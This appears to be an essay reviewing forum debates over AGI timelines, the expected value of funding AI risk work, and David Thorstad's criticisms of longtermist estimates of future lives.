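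The investment argument is the weakest of Mathers's three because, by his own account, AI can be very valuable without being AGI, and investors needn't have any opinion about AGI. He conceded in January that the people investing heavily might not take the AGI talk seriously. Their investment does suggest that they expect fairly rapid progress.

Some of the predictions are easier to check than others. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave a timeline of "thousands of days", which a commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* calculated could mean anything from 5.5 to about 25 years. The upper figure matches Mathers's own median. Anthropic was much more specific, telling the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic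 predicting AGI by early 2027?* spelled out what this would require and expressed scepticism about the prediction.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. Bouchard recounted that Amodei later defended the prediction as true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then, when pressed, said it was true only "on many teams, not uniformly". Amodei was wrong about the date, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it would also have been a mistake to ignore him completely.

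The deadline for Anthropic's larger prediction is a few months away. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in the year's evidence a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and AI's continuing struggles to run a business. An AI system could do Nobel-level work in mathematics and still be unable to do an ordinary manager's job, and Mathers's forecast of "real AGI" depends on both abilities.

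## Why he supports work on AI risk despite long timelines

Mathers thinks AGI is probably about 25 years away, but still thinks effective altruists are right to spend money on AI risk. He explained why in December 2025 in comments on Bouchard's post about an AI bubble. Bouchard hoped that a crash in AI investment would make people rethink their belief in imminent AGI, much as they had looked for lessons after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruism.

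Mathers never set his argument out in steps, but it needs three premises:

1. There is a small but real chance of AGI in the near future.
2. If AGI arrives and goes badly, the losses could be enormous.
3. People can do useful work on the problem now, before anyone has built anything close to AGI.

If all three hold, the work can have a high expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability), even if AGI probably won't arrive soon.

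Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance of AGI in the coming decade and a 10% chance that AGI, if it comes, kills everyone. Suppose also that spending $100 million now removes a thousandth of that danger. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

0.025 × 0.10 × 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 20,000

or one life per $5,000. That happens to match the charity evaluator GiveWell's 2021 estimate for malaria nets, which Thorstad (2023) quotes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. So the bet would be about as good as a leading global health charity, even though there is a 99.75% chance that there was no catastrophe to prevent.

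The result depends heavily on the 0.001, which is also the number we know least about. If the work removes a hundredth of the danger, saving a life costs $500. If it removes none, the money is wasted however high the stakes are. If it adds a thousandth to the danger, it causes 20,000 deaths in expectation. The result also depends on the probability of AGI, which Bouchard put at much less than 0.05% in the next decade. Even at 0.05%, saving a life would cost $250,000.

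### What experts and investors believe

Bouchard cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Mjreard replied that most of them might still give it a chance of 10% or more, which would be plenty to justify the movement's spending. Mjreard argued that anyone who chose "unlikely" when "very unlikely" was available probably had more than 10% in mind.

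Mathers wasn't convinced because, as he rightly said, people attach very different percentages to these words. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 such phrases. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reported that people can interpret the same phrase very differently. But Mathers agreed that the experts evidently didn't think the idea "totally stupid", and that even a fairly low probability of near-term AGI was well worth worrying about.

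He also pointed out that if the other 24% thought scaling would work, that alone would justify spending on AI risk. For example, if they gave it a 50% chance and everyone else gave it 2%, the average estimate would be 13.5%. He suspected, though, that some of the 24% had answered "don't know".

The survey is weaker evidence than either side needed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of respondents as 475, but AAAI (2025) let people choose which topics to answer questions about, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore come from far fewer than 475 people. The statement also gives no date and leaves out new approaches, so a researcher could think scaling is hopeless but expect somebody to find a better method by 2035, or think scaling will work in 2060.

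In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. So Mathers can't assume that most researchers share Hinton and Bengio's concerns. But this doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible, since someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

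Mjreard also cited the stock market as evidence for a 10% chance of AGI. Mathers answered that high technology valuations don't require a chance that high, since AI can be very valuable without AGI. Bouchard agreed, and reported looking at every available analyst report and finding no analyst who seriously considered AGI. The optimistic analysts expected AI to help with spreadsheets, online shopping and customer support.

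This is a problem for Bouchard too, because if investors aren't betting on AGI, a crash would mainly show that they overestimated the profits from ordinary software. David T made a similar point about the internet, which kept growing after many overhyped companies failed. Chappell added that the practical question is whether AGI is likely enough to warrant precautions, and he didn't see how a crash would make it unreasonable to have thought so. Bouchard replied that a crash wouldn't settle the question but might make people more willing to reconsider it.

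### Believers and gamblers

Bouchard blamed much of effective altruism's thinking about AI on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has been very influential. Mathers thought Nick Bostrom was the bigger influence. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, knew William MacAskill and Toby Ord when they were founding the movement, and his Future of Humanity Institute was just down the corridor. Mathers was in Oxford then, though only on the edge of the group, and remembers people discussing AI as a serious contender for the most important cause by 2014. He allowed that some of this might be Yudkowsky's indirect influence, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were always in contact.

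The Oxford group was much more cautious about dates. As Mathers recounted, MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI might be more than 50 years away, or might come within 50 or even 20 years, and cited an estimate of an 8% chance by 2036. Mathers took this as evidence that people were prepared to commit heavily to work on AI risk long before the belief that AGI was imminent became popular. They thought useful work could be done before AGI was close.

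He therefore distinguished people who are convinced that AGI is imminent, often because of ideas from LessWrong, from people who think a small chance of AGI soon makes the work a good bet. He clearly holds the second view. He added that philosophers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had published defences of such bets in journals that reject around 90% of submissions. This only partly answers Bouchard's complaint about a lack of scrutiny. Peer reviewers can check whether it is rational to act on small probabilities, but a funder also needs to know how likely AGI is and whether a particular grant will help.

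The difference also affects how much credibility people could lose if AGI doesn't come. Jason, another commenter, worried that policymakers would stop listening to AI safety advocates if they associated them with predictions of imminent AGI and the bubble then burst. Someone who had said all along that AGI was unlikely by 2030 would lose much less credibility.

Linch, another forum user, objected to Mathers's whole historical explanation, comparing it to explaining Google's use of advertising by recounting which companies it had bought. Linch thought effective altruists consider AGI reasonably likely mainly because the best available evidence supports it, and argued that they would have noticed AI by 2025 even if they had never encountered Bostrom or LessWrong. Mathers conceded that his answer presupposed that effective altruists were wrong, or at best right by luck. He still thought that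 they had, on average, expected AGI too soon and overestimated the risk of an AI takeover, but that work on safety and governance could reasonably have very high expected value.

Mathers may have conceded too much. As Bouchard pointed out, someone can believe in evolution because a biology teacher taught it to her and still be right. Linch's explanation fits people who think AGI is near better than it fits those who act on a small chance of it, because evidence about AI progress doesn't settle whether to act on a 2% chance.

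### Could the money do more good elsewhere, or do harm?

When Arepo objected that money for AI safety could go towards preventing other catastrophes, Mjreard replied that an expected-value calculation already accounts for this. Arepo answered that the result then depends on how likely transformative AI is after this decade, how likely other catastrophes are, and how bad they would be in the long run. Arepo thought it reasonable to put the annual risk of other catastrophes at 1–2%, and to treat a collapse of civilisation as nearly half as bad as extinction.

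Over a decade, those figures amount to roughly a 5–9% chance of extinction. In the illustration above, the chance of extinction from AI is 0.25%, so other catastrophes would be 20 to 35 times as large a problem. AI work could still be the better use of money, but only if each dollar removed a correspondingly larger share of the danger. The objection gets stronger as your probability of AGI falls, so it is a bigger problem for Mathers than for Mjreard, who argued from a 10% chance of AGI this decade.

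Work on AI risk also draws resources away from other causes. Denkenberger wrote that ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, had had to shrink and that several other groups had moved almost entirely to AI. He declared an interest because of his ties to ALLFED. Another commenter, AïdaLahlou, doubted that AI was still neglected, given how many people work on it. Mathers replied that most of them are trying to make AI more capable and reliable, which isn't the same as working to reduce existential risk.

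Some of the work could also make things worse. Arepo cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an AI race with China and Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on data centres. Mjreard answered that very little of effective altruism's money goes to such people. David T's version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it applies to ordinary grants. Effective altruists have donated both to an AI developer that went on to speed AI up and to campaigners who want to pause it. David T thought both donations could be mistakes but could hardly both be good. Mathers didn't reply to either Arepo or David T in the thread, but he needs to answer the objection, since the work's expected value is only high if it helps more than it harms.

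Bouchard disputed the third premise, arguing that if AGI requires science nobody has discovered yet, we can't know what to prepare for, and preparations will be so much more useful later that it makes sense to wait. Mjreard replied that most of the work consists of things like testing current models for dangerous abilities, studying how they work internally, and monitoring computing power. None of this requires knowing how AGI will be designed, although some of it could become obsolete if AGI turns out very different from today's models.

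Delaying work on AI risk is more attractive for someone with Mathers's timelines than for someone who expects AGI by 2030, because most of the risk he foresees comes later. But delay is safe only if a movement recognises when to start and has trained people ready by then. That is a good reason to fund some work now, but it doesn't show that this work should get most of the movement's money.

### His question about David Thorstad

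The illustration counted only people alive today. Longtermists also count everyone who might live in the future, which can make preventing extinction vastly more valuable. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked whether leading organisations or longtermists had properly answered Thorstad's arguments that they greatly overestimate the number of future people.

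One of those arguments is that humanity can survive one danger and then die from another. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's example of a billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, which gives 10^16 future lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction must be below about two in a million per century, and many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%.

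If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% every century, people who survived this century could expect humanity to last about five centuries (1/0.2), counting this one. At 1%, they could expect 100. High risk therefore makes preventing any one extinction less valuable, because something else will probably kill everyone soon afterwards. Thorstad applies this to a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme. Under one set of assumptions, its cost per year of life saved rises from $18–50 to $35,000–100,000 when he assumes a 20% risk per century and counts only the programme's effect on this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

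Thorstad's other argument is that birth rates fall as countries get richer, so we can't assume that future populations will be as large as resources allow. Mathers also reported Thorstad's suggestion that several mistakes in the same direction should make us expect more, but noted that Thorstad probably hadn't looked as hard for mistakes in the other direction.

The most popular reply was from trammell, a commenter who thought others had refuted Thorstad's arguments before he made them. His main example was a case for longtermism by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who argue that giving to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long run than the best global health charity does in the short run. But trammell was answering a different paper by Thorstad and said he wasn't defending work on AI risk, so his reply doesn't help much with Mathers's question.

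Ryan Greenblatt gave a more relevant answer, pointing to the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. He also argued that low birth rates won't last forever, and that people may one day create huge numbers of digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) later quantified the "time of perils" argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. If there is only a 10% chance that such lasting safety is possible, and a 10% chance that we reach it if we avoid a given catastrophe, the value of preventing that catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. That reduction hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people.

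That argument works arithmetically, but it relies on small chances of astronomically large payoffs. In a podcast interview quoted in the replies to Mathers, Thorstad said longtermists always tell him their case would still hold if their estimates were a few zeros smaller. He doubts it would hold against all his objections together.

Mathers's own estimate, in a comment from around the same time, supports Greenblatt's answer. He gave at least a 25% chance that existential risk would fall below 1 in 100,000 per century after a few generations of expansion to other stars. He reasoned that most dangers other than AI threaten only a single planet, and that the speed of light makes it hard for any disaster to reach every colony at once. At that level of risk, humanity could expect to last 100,000 centuries. Even a 5% chance of getting there (an invented figure) would add 5,000 centuries to humanity's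 expected future, which would be only 5 centuries at a constant 20% risk per century.

But his 25% assumes that people settle other stars at all, and Mathers thinks they might not bother if nobody on Earth gains from it. In a 2023 post he also argued that governments might prefer to bring resources back to the solar system, because distant settlements would be almost impossible to govern. He has some sympathy with Thorstad's view that if we keep finding large errors in these estimates, we should eventually stop trusting them. He thinks Thorstad pushes his points too far, but found it "disturbing" that leading organisations seemed to have ignored the work.

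Nobody in the thread produced the official response he had asked for. Trammell admitted that no direct response existed, and explained that most of the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had moved on to philosophical questions about AI.

Mathers did mention that AI safety work might be worth its cost for the people alive today, a case that Thorstad's arguments about the size of the future wouldn't affect. But he didn't give a probability in either discussion that AGI would cause human extinction, so we can't tell whether he thinks the work is worth its cost on those grounds.
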